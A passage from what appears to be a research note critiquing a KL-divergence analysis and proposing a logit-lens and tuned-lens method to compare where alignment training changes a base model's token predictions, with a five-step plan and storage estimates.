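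These results don't show whether alignment changes predictions where the base model was unsure, because each KL divergence compares a model with itself, not the base model with the aligned one. Matching on final entropy also selects positions where the two models are equally confident, whereas the question is whether and how alignment changed the base model's prediction at a given position.

1. Collect responses from both models to ordinary and harmful prompts.
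2. Run both models on every response and record $H_B$, $H_A$, the JS divergence and both top tokens at each position.
3. Read every layer of both models with one tuned lens, trained on the base model.
4. Group the positions by $H_B$ and by place in the response, then compare changed and unchanged positions within each group.
5. At a sample of changed positions, force each model's token and check whether the response's meaning or its safety changes.

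Storage would be the main practical difficulty. For a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logit lens produces 1.2 billion probabilities for a 300-token response. Calculating the measures during the run and saving only the results would avoid both the storage problem and truncation errors.

The most useful comparison would be among positions where the base model was confident. If the token that alignment later promoted already had a high probability in the base model's middle layers, applying the logit lens to the base model could help find changes that its entropy does not reveal. But if that token became probable only in the aligned model, neither the base model's final probabilities nor its lens readings would be likely to reveal those changes.
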